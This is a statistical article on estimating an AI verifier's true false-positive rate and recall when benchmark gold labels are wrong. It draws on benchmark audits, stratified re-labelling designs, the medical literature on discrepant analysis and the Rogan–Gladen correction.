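Radiology departments can use language models to turn radiologists' reports into yes-or-no labels, then use those labels to evaluate models that read the scans. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated how errors in these labels would affect the evaluation. They generated 10,000 synthetic cases at a prevalence of 10%, 30%, 70% or 90%, and varied the labels' sensitivity and specificity separately from 90% to 100% in one-point steps. The diagnostic model's true sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, 95%, 98% or 100%, depending on the experiment. For each combination of label error rates, they ran 5,000 trials in which the model and the labels erred independently. They also calculated the best and worst results that any overlap between the two sets of errors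 could produce.

At 90% prevalence, with labels that missed 10% of the disease, a perfect model that raised no false alarms had a measured specificity of about 53%, or a false-positive rate of 47%. The exact formula gives the same figure, but the approximation gives 90% and is useless here because mislabelled cases make up nearly half of the gold-negative group. If the labels had missed only 1% of the disease, the exact formula gives a measured false-positive rate of 8.3%.

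At 10% prevalence, labels with 90% specificity reduced a perfect model's measured sensitivity to about 53%. The paper's abstract gives the label specificity as 95%, but its results section gives 90%, which matches the formula; 95% would give a measured sensitivity of 69%. For a model with a true sensitivity of 95%, even the best-case measured sensitivity was below 95% whenever the labels' specificity was under 95%.

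The trials almost always understated performance because they drew the errors independently, an assumption that Chavoshi and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice. Their range calculations show how much this assumption matters. At 10% prevalence, with labels that were 90% sensitive and 95% specific, the best and worst measured sensitivities of the 95% model were 37 points apart.

They recommend prompts that favour the labeller's sensitivity when a finding is common. The equivalent for a verifier audit is a labeller that rarely calls a correct response incorrect. With π = 50%, f = 0.1% and r = 95%, a lenient labeller with β = 0.1% and α = 20% gives a measured false-positive rate of 0.22%, compared with 2.0% for a labeller that errs 2% of the time in each direction. However, a lenient labeller may pass the same wrong responses as the verifier, and those would then be missing from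 the false-positive count.

### Comparing two verifiers on the same labels

One might hope that the floor cancels out when two verifiers face the same responses and the same labels. Let w be the share of gold-incorrect responses that are truly correct. It doesn't depend on the verifier, and under conditional independence

apparent false-positive rate = (1 − w)f + wr

If two verifiers have the same recall, the one with the lower true false-positive rate also has the lower measured rate, and the wrong labels only shrink the gap. If their recalls differ, the order can reverse. With w = 2%, a verifier with r = 95% and f = 0.1% has a measured rate of 2.0%, while one with r = 85% and f = 0.2% has a measured rate of 1.9%. The second appears slightly better even though its true false-positive rate is twice as high.

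Ranking verifiers by Youden's J or by precision is safer. Independent label errors shrink J by the same factor for every verifier, and apparent precision rises with true precision if α + β is below 1. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) cites a proof by Menon and colleagues that balanced error, which is (1 − J)/2, is the only measure built from the two error rates whose optimum stays the same under such noise, whatever the noise rates and base rate. Measured precision ranks the two verifiers above correctly, but the values are 97.9% and 97.8%, a gap smaller than the sampling error in an audit of 20,000, so a larger audit set does help here.

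Two verifiers' measured false positive rates are also comparable only if both were measured on the same responses, because a difference in the share of correct responses can make the better verifier look worse. If 0.5% of labels are wrong, a verifier with a true false positive rate of 1% has a measured rate of 1.5% when 50% of the responses are correct, while a verifier with a true rate of 0.1% has a measured rate of 4.2% when 90% are correct.

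Without conditional independence, measured false-positive rates can rank verifiers in the wrong order even when their recalls are equal. In the earlier example, the labels wrongly reject 200 of 10,000 correct responses. Suppose a new verifier, with the same 95% recall but a true false-positive rate of 1%, also rejects all 200, perhaps because it and the labels both reject the same notation. None of the 200 count as false positives, so its measured rate is 0.98%. The verifier with a true rate of 0.1% and independent errors has a measured rate of 2.0%.

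Correcting wrong labels can leave classifiers' accuracy rankings almost unchanged. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a study of ten datasets, reports that correcting the labels did not change the models' relative rankings. Guo found that corrected labels moved the top ten models by at most two places on part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model could not classify. But the 2021 study also found that, on the mislabelled examples, larger models matched the wrong labels better than smaller models did and the corrected labels worse. Accuracy averages over every example, so a small mislabelled group has little effect on it. When false positives are rare, that group makes up most of the false positives counted.

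## How often gold labels have been found wrong

Measuring a rare false-positive rate requires gold labels that almost never reject a correct response, yet benchmark audits have reported errors in 5% to 63% of problems. Most of these figures can't be used as β or α, because the audits counted something other than wrong labels on responses.

### Four figures from one survey

Gupta and Joshi list four error rates, each with a different denominator: 11% of HumanEval solutions, about 20% of PRM800K labels, 62% of a text-to-SQL sample, and 16.4% of a set of answers collected as wrong.

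The 11% comes from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). The research team rewrote the reference solutions for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, and compared the outputs of the old and new versions. Of the 18 faulty originals they found, ten had wrong logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were only slow. In one, a missing pair of brackets makes a date checker reject the 31st of every month. A slow reference still gives the right output, and an edge-case fault makes a label wrong only if a test covers that case, so the share of tasks with wrong labels is probably below 11%.

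PRM800K holds human ratings of individual steps in model-written mathematics solutions. Gupta and Joshi take the 20% error rate from DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper on a mathematics model, and don't report who re-checked the ratings or how the ratings to re-check were chosen. The 20% is a rate per step, and a solution has many steps.

The other two figures come from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. A text-to-SQL system translates a question in English into a database query, and the BIRD benchmark pairs such questions with gold queries. Zhu and Kang drew 600 pairs at random from BIRD's training set. One author proposed corrections, a second checked them, and another author settled the two disagreements. They corrected 372 pairs, or 62%.

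The 16.4% is a share of answers, which is closer to the figure needed for a correction. An earlier project had collected a small model's supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems, to use as deliberately wrong keys in a training experiment. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these by hand and found that eight were right. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the collected answers with the list using a rule-based checker and a second model, and inspected samples of the second model's decisions. This process removed 16.4% of the answers. Some were valid alternatives that the original key omitted, and others matched the key but were in a form the original checker did not recognise. The true share may be higher, because if it were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more right answers only about 1% of the time.

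Even an exact figure here would be w, the share of gold-incorrect responses that are truly correct, rather than β. Converting one to the other requires g, the share of all responses that the labels call correct. If the labels never accept a wrong answer,

β = w(1 − g) / [w(1 − g) + g]

With w = 16.4%, β is 39.6% when g is 20%, 14.1% when g is 50% and 3.9% when g is 80%. We can't estimate g from rejected answers alone, and that includes an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

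### Flawed problems in benchmarks

Several audits in 2026 re-examined benchmark problems. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, covered part of BIRD and a second text-to-SQL benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records corrections to a set of very hard mathematics problems. Two OpenAI audits concern SWE-bench, which takes programming tasks from real software projects and grades solutions with hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers SWE-bench Verified, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the harder SWE-bench Pro.

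| Benchmark | Who re-checked | What they examined | What counted as a flaw | Found flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD Mini-Dev | A model agent, then two authors for each flagged item | All 498 problems by agent; flagged and similar ones by hand | Query at odds with the question, data or domain facts; ambiguous question | 263 (52.8%) |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | As above | The 121 problems with public gold queries | As above | 76 (62.8%) |
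| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review, then people | All 350 problems | Anything that led to a correction or removal | 147 (42%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least six engineers per problem | 138 of 500, which OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | Tests or wording that make the task extremely hard or impossible | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Model agents with a researcher; separately, five engineers per problem | 286 of 731, which an automated filter had flagged | Over-strict or lax tests; vague or misleading wording | 200 by the first route, 249 by the second (27.4% and 34.1% of 731) |

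These rates depend heavily on how thoroughly the auditors checked. At the benchmark's launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, after an AI-assisted review, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported fatal errors in about a third of problems, and the June correction raised the figure to 42%. Any growth in the benchmark since launch seems unlikely to explain an eightfold rise.

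BIRD Mini-Dev shows the same pattern. An earlier audit by a team of SQL experts found errors in 161 of the same 498 problems (32.3%), while Jin and Zhu found errors in 263. Jin and Zhu's agent missed about 23 of the 161, so some errors have probably escaped both audits. A wide definition of error, however, raises the count. About 30% of the flawed problems had an ambiguous question, and a response to one of these may still get the right label.

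The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified comes from a sample of problems that models failed. These are the problems most likely to be flawed, because a test that rejects correct code makes a model fail. The percentage corresponds to 82 problems. If the 362 problems outside the sample had no flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. Reviewers would also seldom see problems whose tests accept wrong code, because models tend to pass them. A random sample would avoid both biases.

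For SWE-bench Pro, the filter screened every task, but the figures count all 445 unflagged tasks as sound. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about lax tests, which the engineers named as the main issue in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, so the uncertainty is greatest for the flaws that contribute to α. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, describes an independent audit of the whole set that judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or over-narrow tests. Those flaws mostly contribute to β, while OpenAI's higher total also includes lax tests.

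### Audits of individual responses

Re-checks of labels on individual responses seem to be rarer, and they often cover only responses labeled correct or only those labeled incorrect. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) reports 557 wrong solutions from six models that each attempted the 164 HumanEval tasks. Of these, 19 had passed the tests and were found to be wrong by a manual search. If the test results were the gold labels, α would be about 3.4%, or more if the search missed any. The study gives no β because the search covered only passing solutions.

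METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) also does not check the code changes that failed automated grading. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers to review changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated grader. It assumed the maintainers would reject every change that failed the grader, and called this assumption fairly reasonable. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, published two weeks earlier, casts doubt on it, because about 49 of the 138 audited problems had tests that enforced details the task never mentioned. METR included a useful control, the original human-written changes. The projects had already accepted these, so any that a reviewer rejects show that the reviewer's standard differs from the one the project first applied.

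Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, checked SWE-bench Pro's graders for both false negatives and false positives. It ran ten agent set-ups three times on each of 30 random tasks and had a language model judge every solution. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the graders gave the wrong verdict on roughly a third of the trials. Datacurve's breakdown is 24% false negatives and 8.5% false positives. These are probably shares of all trials, since they add up to 32.5%. If so, and if half the solutions were truly correct, the share of correct solutions rejected (β) would be 48% and the share of incorrect ones accepted (α) would be 17%. Some accounts read 24% and 8.5% as β and α themselves, but the overall error rate would then have to lie between those two figures. The results also depend on a language model's judgement, and Datacurve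 has an interest in them.

### From flawed problems to wrong labels

Most labels can be right even when most answer keys are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a training method that uses a model's own majority answer as the key. At the start of training, only 37% of the keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong key.

Jin and Zhu measured how often correcting real annotation errors changes a system's grade. They took 100 random BIRD problems, corrected 48, and ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the original and corrected versions. On average, a system's grade changed on about 24 problems, half the number corrected, with 16 going from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong.

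The averages don't show how much the systems differed. One called CHESS rose from 62 right answers to 81, with 26 gains and 7 losses. If the corrected grades are right, the old labels rejected 26 of its 81 correct responses (β = 32%) and accepted 7 of its 19 incorrect ones (α = 37%). SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56 to 52, and the same calculation gives a β of 17% and an α of 27%. These values are rough because a correction often changed the question too, so the system was then answering a different question, as in 14 of CHESS's 26 gains. On two other problems, SFT CodeS-15B lost credit because it had made the same mistake as the annotators, omitting a keyword that removes duplicates.

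Unequal error rates can reorder a leaderboard. The 16 systems' rankings on the original and corrected problems had a rank correlation of only 0.32, whereas corrected labels barely changed the rankings in the image-classification studies. Sampling noise is probably not the main reason for the reordering, since rankings on the original 100 problems had a correlation of 0.85 with those on the full benchmark.

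To illustrate the conversion, suppose the 20,000 responses in the worked audit consist of 10 correct and 10 incorrect responses to each of 1,000 programming problems, and a re-check finds 100 of the problems flawed.

| Flaw | Problems | Correct responses | Of these, gold "incorrect" | Incorrect responses | Of these, gold "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand an unstated function name | 40 | 400 | 200 | 400 | 0 |
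| Expected outputs are wrong | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Tests are too lax | 40 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 80 |
| Reference solution is slow | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| None | 900 | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 10,000 | 100 |

Ten per cent of the problems are flawed, but β is 300/10,000 = 3% and α is 100/10,000 = 1%, as in the worked audit. Using 10% for β with the correct α would give a false-positive rate of −7% for a verifier whose true rate is 1%.

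In general,

β = Σ mₖsₖ

where mₖ is the share of all truly correct responses that belong to problems with flaw k, and sₖ is the share of those that the gold labels reject. The formula for α is the same with incorrect responses and wrong acceptances. A problem-level audit usually gives neither m nor s, and both depend on the model that wrote the responses. If the flawed problems were harder, so that only a quarter of the responses to them were correct, β in the example would fall to 1.6% and α would rise to 1.4%.

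The s for an over-strict test can also fall because a model has seen the original code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. The tests would reject an equally sound fix from another model if the fix lacked that parameter. A β estimated on one model's responses may therefore not hold for another's, even on the same problems.

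## Re-labelling a sample to estimate the gold labels' error rate

Published audits rarely give β and α for the responses a team has, so a team that needs these rates must measure them. Usually an adjudicator, someone who labels more carefully than whoever made the gold labels, re-labels a random sample of the audit set. Careful labels are expensive, so the choice of sample matters a lot. We assume for now that the adjudicator is always right.

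### Double sampling

The basic design dates from 1970, and statisticians call it double sampling. Every item gets a cheap label that is sometimes wrong, and a random subsample also gets an expensive label that is right. One could average the expensive labels and ignore the rest. Double sampling instead uses the subsample to learn how often each cheap label is right, then applies that to the whole set:

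estimated base rate = g × (share of gold-correct responses that are truly correct) + (1 − g) × (share of gold-incorrect responses that are truly correct)

Here g is the share of the whole audit set with a gold label of "correct", and the two shares in brackets come from the subsample. In the 20,000-response audit, g is 49%. In a subsample that mirrored the whole set, the two shares would be 99.0% and 2.9%, and the formula would give the true base rate of 50%.

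With n expensive labels and N cheap ones, the variance of this estimate is approximately

π(1 − π) × [(1 − K)/n + K/N]

where K is the squared correlation between the cheap label and the truth. K is 0.92 in the worked audit. With 500 re-labelled responses the standard error is 0.7 points, against 2.2 points for the 500 careful labels alone, and matching it without the gold labels would take about 4,900 careful labels. If the gold labels were worthless, K would be 0 and the estimate would be no better than the subsample's own average, but it would still be unbiased. Bad cheap labels only cost precision.

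The same formula gives the cheapest design for a given standard error, which is to re-label n of the N responses, where n/N = √[((1 − K)/K) × (cost of a gold label / cost of a careful label)]. If K is 0.92 and a careful label costs 100 times as much as a gold label, this means re-labelling about one response in 34.

### Sampling within the four cells

The verdict and the gold label sort an audit set into four cells, and the team can draw a separate random sample from each. Let Nₕ be the number of responses in cell h, nₕ the number re-checked there, and pₕ the share of those that the adjudicator finds correct. The cell then holds an estimated Nₕpₕ correct responses and Nₕ(1 − pₕ) incorrect ones, and adding these up gives every rate:

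| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Nₕpₕ summed over the two accepted cells | Nₕpₕ summed over all four |
| False-positive rate | Nₕ(1 − pₕ) summed over the two accepted cells | Nₕ(1 − pₕ) summed over all four |
| β | Nₕpₕ summed over the two gold-incorrect cells | Nₕpₕ summed over all four |
| α | Nₕ(1 − pₕ) summed over the two gold-correct cells | Nₕ(1 − pₕ) summed over all four |

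None of this assumes that the verifier and the gold labels err independently. Recall and the false-positive rate can also be estimated directly, so this verifier's estimates need no further correction. The estimates of α and β are useful for other verifiers scored on the same labels, either in a correction formula or as priors in a Bayesian analysis.

For the false-positive rate, the variance is approximately

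(1/M²) × Σ Nₕ²eₕ²(1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

where M is the number of truly incorrect responses and eₕ is 1 − f in the accepted cells and f in the rejected ones. With f at 1%, uncertainty about the rejected cells hardly matters. If every re-check costs the same and the samples are small next to their cells, the variance is smallest when nₕ is proportional to Nₕeₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. A cell deserves more re-checks if it is large or if its responses are a mixture of correct and incorrect. For the other rates only eₕ changes. With β, for example, it is 1 − β in the gold-incorrect cells and β in the gold-correct ones.

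The table divides 600 re-checks of the worked audit by this rule, depending on which rate the team wants to know.

| Cell | Responses | Wrong gold labels | Re-checks to estimate f | To estimate β | To estimate α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, gold "correct" | 9,216 | 1 | 213 | 3 | 180 |
| Accepted, gold "incorrect" | 384 | 285 | 373 | 180 | 3 |
| Rejected, gold "correct" | 584 | 99 | 5 | 7 | 410 |
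| Rejected, gold "incorrect" | 9,816 | 15 | 9 | 410 | 7 |

With these allocations, the standard error is about 0.2 points for β and 0.1 for α. A team that wants all of the rates has to compromise. A sensible start is to re-check most of the items in the two small disagreement cells and use the remaining re-checks on the two large cells.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared allocation rules by simulation. They had language models answer MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and state their confidence in each answer, then sorted the answers into confidence bands. Taking the benchmark's key as the truth, they simulated auditing a small sample of answers 5,000 times and measured how far the estimates fell from the model's score on all the answers. For GPT-5.5, which scored 80.54%, auditing 200 answers gave a root-mean-square error of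 4.56 points with equal numbers from each band, 2.46 with numbers proportional to band size, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation calculated from the true answers. Bias was near zero under all three rules, even though the models' stated confidence was badly calibrated, because the bands affect only how the sample is divided.

Equal allocation did badly because most of the answers were in a few bands, and it used many of its labels on bands that were nearly empty. Two hundred answers drawn at random without bands would have an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than not stratifying. Proportional allocation brought a modest gain, since about 250 unstratified labels would have done as well.

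A verifier audit should not sample in proportion to cell size. Choi and colleagues were estimating overall accuracy, to which every answer contributes equally, but a false-positive rate depends heavily on the 384 accepted, gold-incorrect responses. Proportional sampling would give that cell about 12 of the 600 re-checks. In the worked audit, the standard error for f is 0.49 points with proportional allocation, 0.13 with equal allocation and 0.07 with Neyman allocation.

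The 0.07 is too optimistic, though, because Neyman allocation requires the shares pₕ, which are the quantities the audit is meant to estimate. The usual solution is to estimate them from a small pilot sample, but if the pilot finds no errors in a cell, the estimated variance is zero and the formula allocates no more re-checks to that cell. In this audit, the 213 re-checks of the accepted, gold-correct cell would almost certainly find no errors, yet finding none in 213 is still compatible with about 130 wrong responses in that cell, which would add 1.3 points to the false-positive rate. Every large cell therefore needs a minimum number of re-checks, whatever the pilot finds.

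The re-checks should also cover many different problems. In the programming example, where each of 1,000 problems had 20 responses, all 300 wrongly rejected responses came from 50 problems. Re-checking every response to 30 random problems (600 responses) would estimate β with a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 1.0 point for 600 responses drawn at random from the whole set. Similar clustering probably explains why Zhang's interval for the share of flagged programs that were actually wrong was 24 points wide. With 2,821 independent programs, it would have been under four points wide.

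### Re-checking only the disagreements

A team short of adjudicators may want to re-check only the 968 responses on which the verifier and the gold label disagree. In the worked audit, this corrects every wrong label in the two disagreement cells. If the team assumes the other labels are right, it estimates a false-positive rate of 0.99% and a recall of 95.1%, almost exactly the true values. It misses only 16 wrong labels, one of them among the 9,216 accepted responses with a gold label of correct.

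That success depends on the errors being independent. The audit's four counts also fit a verifier with a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 2% that shares 116 of the gold labels' errors. If 100 of those shared errors are wrong responses that both the verifier and the gold labels accept, they fall in the cell of 9,216 responses, which nobody checks.

| | Independent errors | 116 shared errors |
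|---|---|---|
| True false-positive rate | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| Measured against the gold labels | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| After re-checking every disagreement | 0.99% | 1.01% |
| After also re-checking 300 accepted, gold-correct responses (likely result) | 0.99% (none found wrong) | 1.9% (three found wrong) |

If only the disagreements are re-checked, the two verifiers look the same. Re-checking 300 responses in the large cell gives a 96% chance of finding at least one of its 100 hidden errors, and each error found represents about 31 responses in the cell.

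If the 300 re-checks find no errors, the hidden errors are probably few, but they could still matter. If 1% of the labels in the cell were wrong, 300 random draws would include no errors with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper limit on the error share is therefore about 1%, or about 92 responses, which amounts to 0.9 points of false-positive rate. The false-positive rate would then be between 1.0% and 1.9%. To reduce the allowance for hidden errors to 0.1 points, an adjudicator would have to check about 2,400 of the 9,216 responses and find no errors.

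Medical researchers argued for years about this shortcut, which they called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. In the 1990s, laboratories used it to evaluate DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia. Green, Black and Johnson (1998) explain in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* that a new test that is more sensitive than the reference will flag many infected people whom the reference misses. Laboratories ran a further test on those people's specimens and reclassified people as infected if it confirmed the new test's result. Hadgu (1996) objected in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* that the resulting sensitivity and specificity estimates are biased upward even when the further test is perfect.

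Hadgu is right that, with a perfect resolver, the bias never works against the new test. The only errors left in the table are those that the new test and the reference both made, and the table counts each of them as a success for the new test. Defenders of the method claimed that specificity after resolution is usually less biased than specificity measured against culture. The typhoid example of Storey and colleagues, which assumes independent errors, gives some support to both sides. Perfect re-testing of every disagreement raises the new test's specificity from 82.2% to 90.2%, close to the true 90%, but it also raises the sensitivity from the correct 80% to 88.9%. The sensitivity is too high because both tests missed the same 20 infected patients, who are never re-tested and so are left out of the count of infected patients.

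Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the claim about specificity, using a published example in which both rates came out too high by a clinically important margin. Hadgu also objected in principle to letting a new test help decide who is truly ill. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the bias is usually positive and that its size can be predicted from the accuracy of the tests involved. By the time McAdam (2000) reviewed the method in *Discrepant Analysis*, the argument was going against it. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, reports that McAdam also found the method inherently biased, after a hypothetical example in which it markedly inflated the estimates.

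The FDA, the US drug and device regulator, sided with the critics. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003), a draft for comment, concluded that there seems to be no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the discrepant results. It said a perfect resolver can show which of the two tests is right more often, but not by how much. That last point looks too pessimistic, because two labels that agree are both right or both wrong, so agreements don't affect the difference in overall accuracy. In the worked audit, the verifier is right on 384 of the 968 disagreements and the gold label on 584, so the gold labels are more accurate by exactly 200 responses in 20,000, or one percentage point. The disagreements can't show how accurate either of them is, but a team that only wants to know which of two verifiers is more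 accurate can re-check just the responses on which they differ.

FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007, final version) gives the remedy described above, which is to use the best standard on all the disagreements and on a random sample of the agreements, then compute adjusted estimates. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, are more cautious and say it has yet to be shown whether such modified versions remove the bias. These versions do remove it, apart from sampling error, if the resolver is perfect and the weights are correct, but the caution is fair if the resolver makes errors.

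Discrepant resolution is still used, mostly because it is cheap. To save money and time, *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* took the majority of three tests, including the new one, as the truth whenever the new test and the comparator disagreed. Since those two tests are already split, the third always decides, so this majority rule is equivalent to discrepant resolution. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 discrepant results, failed to resolve 34 of them, and reported that positive agreement had improved to 95.3%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* handled discrepancies better. It re-tested the discordant specimens and described the results, but left the primary agreement figures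 unchanged.

### Sampling so that the selection can be undone

Re-checked responses chosen by cell are unrepresentative of the audit set, so rates computed directly from them are wrong. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Suppose a team re-checks 500 random accepted responses and 100 random rejected ones. It should find about 495 correct and 5 incorrect among the accepted, and 5 correct and 95 incorrect among the rejected. Computing rates directly from these counts gives a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 5%, but the true values are 95% and 1%.

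The precision estimate of 99% is still correct because precision depends only on accepted responses, which the team sampled at random. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same point about predictive values, which stay unbiased as long as the choice of whom to verify depends only on the test result. A team that re-checks the accepted responses that users complained about will get precision wrong as well, because its choice also depends on the complaints.

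Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It takes the share of correct responses among the re-checked ones with a given verdict and applies it to all responses with that verdict. In the example, each re-checked accepted response stands for 19.2 responses (9,600/500) and each re-checked rejected response for 104 (10,400/100), and the weighted counts recover the true rates. The stratified estimator does the same with four cells instead of two verdicts. This also answers Hadgu's objection of principle, because the weights cancel the verdict's influence on how likely a response is to be re-checked, and the verdict doesn't affect the adjudicator's decision.

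For the repair to work, every response must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. It is best to fix the probabilities and draw the sample by computer before anyone reads a response. If someone later has a suspicious response checked, the finding should count only for that response. Re-checking only disagreements fails because the agreements have no chance of selection, which weighting cannot correct.

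Missing answers also make the repair unreliable. Adjudicators give up on some items, presumably more often on hard ones, where the gold label is also more likely to be wrong. If they abandoned 40 of the 384 responses that the verifier accepted and the gold labels marked incorrect, the number of real false positives would be uncertain by 40. A rate whose true value is 1% would then be uncertain by 0.4 percentage points. Reporting that range is safer than assuming the abandoned items resemble the others.

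### Adjudicators who see too much, and adjudicators who err

Adjudicators should not see the verdict or the gold label. If an adjudicator re-checks the disagreements and accepts the displayed label without checking it on one item in five, the estimated false-positive rate is about 1.6% when the gold label is displayed and about 0.8% when the verdict is displayed. Hiding both is not enough if the adjudicator knows that the queue contains only disagreements, because every item is then known to be in dispute. Mixing in the sampled agreements solves this and requires no extra labelling. The adjudicator also should not work from the answer key that produced the gold labels.

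Teams often report how well two annotators agree as evidence that their labels are accurate. It is weak evidence. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, and when they agree, either neither is wrong or both are. So

first annotator's error rate + second annotator's error rate = disagreement rate + 2 × (share of items both get wrong)

The disagreement rate is the only observable quantity on the right-hand side, and it sets a minimum for the annotators' average error rate. Two annotators who each err on 5% of items will agree on 90.5% of them if their errors are independent and on all of them if they make the same mistakes. So annotators can agree perfectly at any error rate. The FDA guidance warns that two tests can agree well and both perform poorly, and the FDA draft adds that agreement changes with prevalence even when the tests stay the same. The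 draft also dismisses repeating the same test when two tests disagree on a sample. For the same reason, having the original annotator re-label items mostly measures that annotator's consistency.

If the adjudicator errs 1% of the time in each direction, then under the four-cell design it wrongly marks about 92 of the 9,216 accepted, gold-correct responses as incorrect (or the equivalent share of a sample). The estimated false-positive rate is then 1.9%, nearly double the true rate. The adjudicator's errors put a floor under the measured rate, just as the gold labels' errors did. Re-checking only the disagreements with the same adjudicator gives 1.0%, because the adjudicator never sees those 9,216 responses. So when errors are independent, the biased shortcut is more accurate than the valid design, but a team can't tell from the four counts whether errors are independent.

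A second opinion on each accepted, gold-correct response that the adjudicator calls incorrect fixes this problem. In a sample of 300, there would be about three false alarms plus any real errors to review, which adds little work. This is discrepant resolution again, because nobody reviews the items the adjudicator passed, but the bias it causes here is small. If the adjudicator misses one hidden error in ten, the estimated number of hidden errors is a tenth too low, whereas without the second opinion the false alarms would have made it too high by 92.

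The FDA draft goes further and claims that an imperfect adjudicator gives no useful information about the new test. That seems too strong for an adjudicator whose errors are much rarer than the gold labels' and have different causes. But the claim holds for an adjudicator who makes the same mistakes as the verifier and the gold labels. If all three accept a fluent proof that asserts its hard step without proving it, re-checking by that adjudicator won't find the error.

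Teams can measure the adjudicator's error rates by planting items whose correct label they already know, such as a verified solution, or the same solution with a wrong final answer. The planted items have to look like the rest of the queue. Estimating an error rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.3 points takes about 1,100 planted items of the relevant kind. The estimate will probably still be too low, because a team can only plant errors it knows how to make, and a changed final answer is much easier to catch than a plausible gap in an argument.

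## Correcting the measured rates when the gold labels' error rates are known

Re-labelling a sample of the audit set gives a verifier's true rates directly. Often, though, the careful labels come from other data. For example, a team may have measured its annotators' β and α on last month's responses and have only the four counts for a new verifier on this month's. If the verifier and the labels err independently, the team can use β and α to calculate the true rates from the apparent ones.

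The four counts aren't enough to correct the measured rates. Because their total is fixed, they provide only three independent numbers, and there are five unknowns: π, r, f, β and α. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, classify the medical methods by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent counts. With two imperfect tests and one group of patients, researchers must get at least two of the unknowns from outside the study. If β and α are known, three unknowns remain to estimate from the three numbers.

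### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Take any group of responses, and let θ be the share that is truly correct and s the share that the gold labels call correct. The two are related in the same way as true and apparent precision:

s = θ(1 − β) + (1 − θ)α = α + θ(1 − α − β)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (s − α) / (1 − α − β)

If nothing in the group were correct, a share α of it would still be labeled correct, so the formula first subtracts α. The denominator is Youden's J for the labels.

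Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, published this formula for estimating how common a disease is. They warned that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence, and argued that a procedure that detects disease no better than chance should not be called a test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula still works for labels that are worse than chance. It fails only when the labels' J is exactly zero.

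The same formula corrects a model's benchmark pass rate for a judge's errors. For a verifier audit, we apply it separately to the accepted responses and to the whole audit set. In the 20,000-response audit, β is 3% and α is 1%, so the denominator is 0.96.

| Group | Gold "correct" | Corrected share | Truly correct | Truly incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 responses | 49.0% | 50.0% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
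| 9,600 accepted | 96.0% | 98.96% | 9,500 | 100 |
| 10,400 rejected (by subtraction) | 5.6% | 4.8% | 500 | 9,900 |

The corrected share is precision among the accepted responses and π in the whole set. The correction recovers the true recall, 9,500/10,000 = 95%, and the true false-positive rate, 100/10,000 = 1%.

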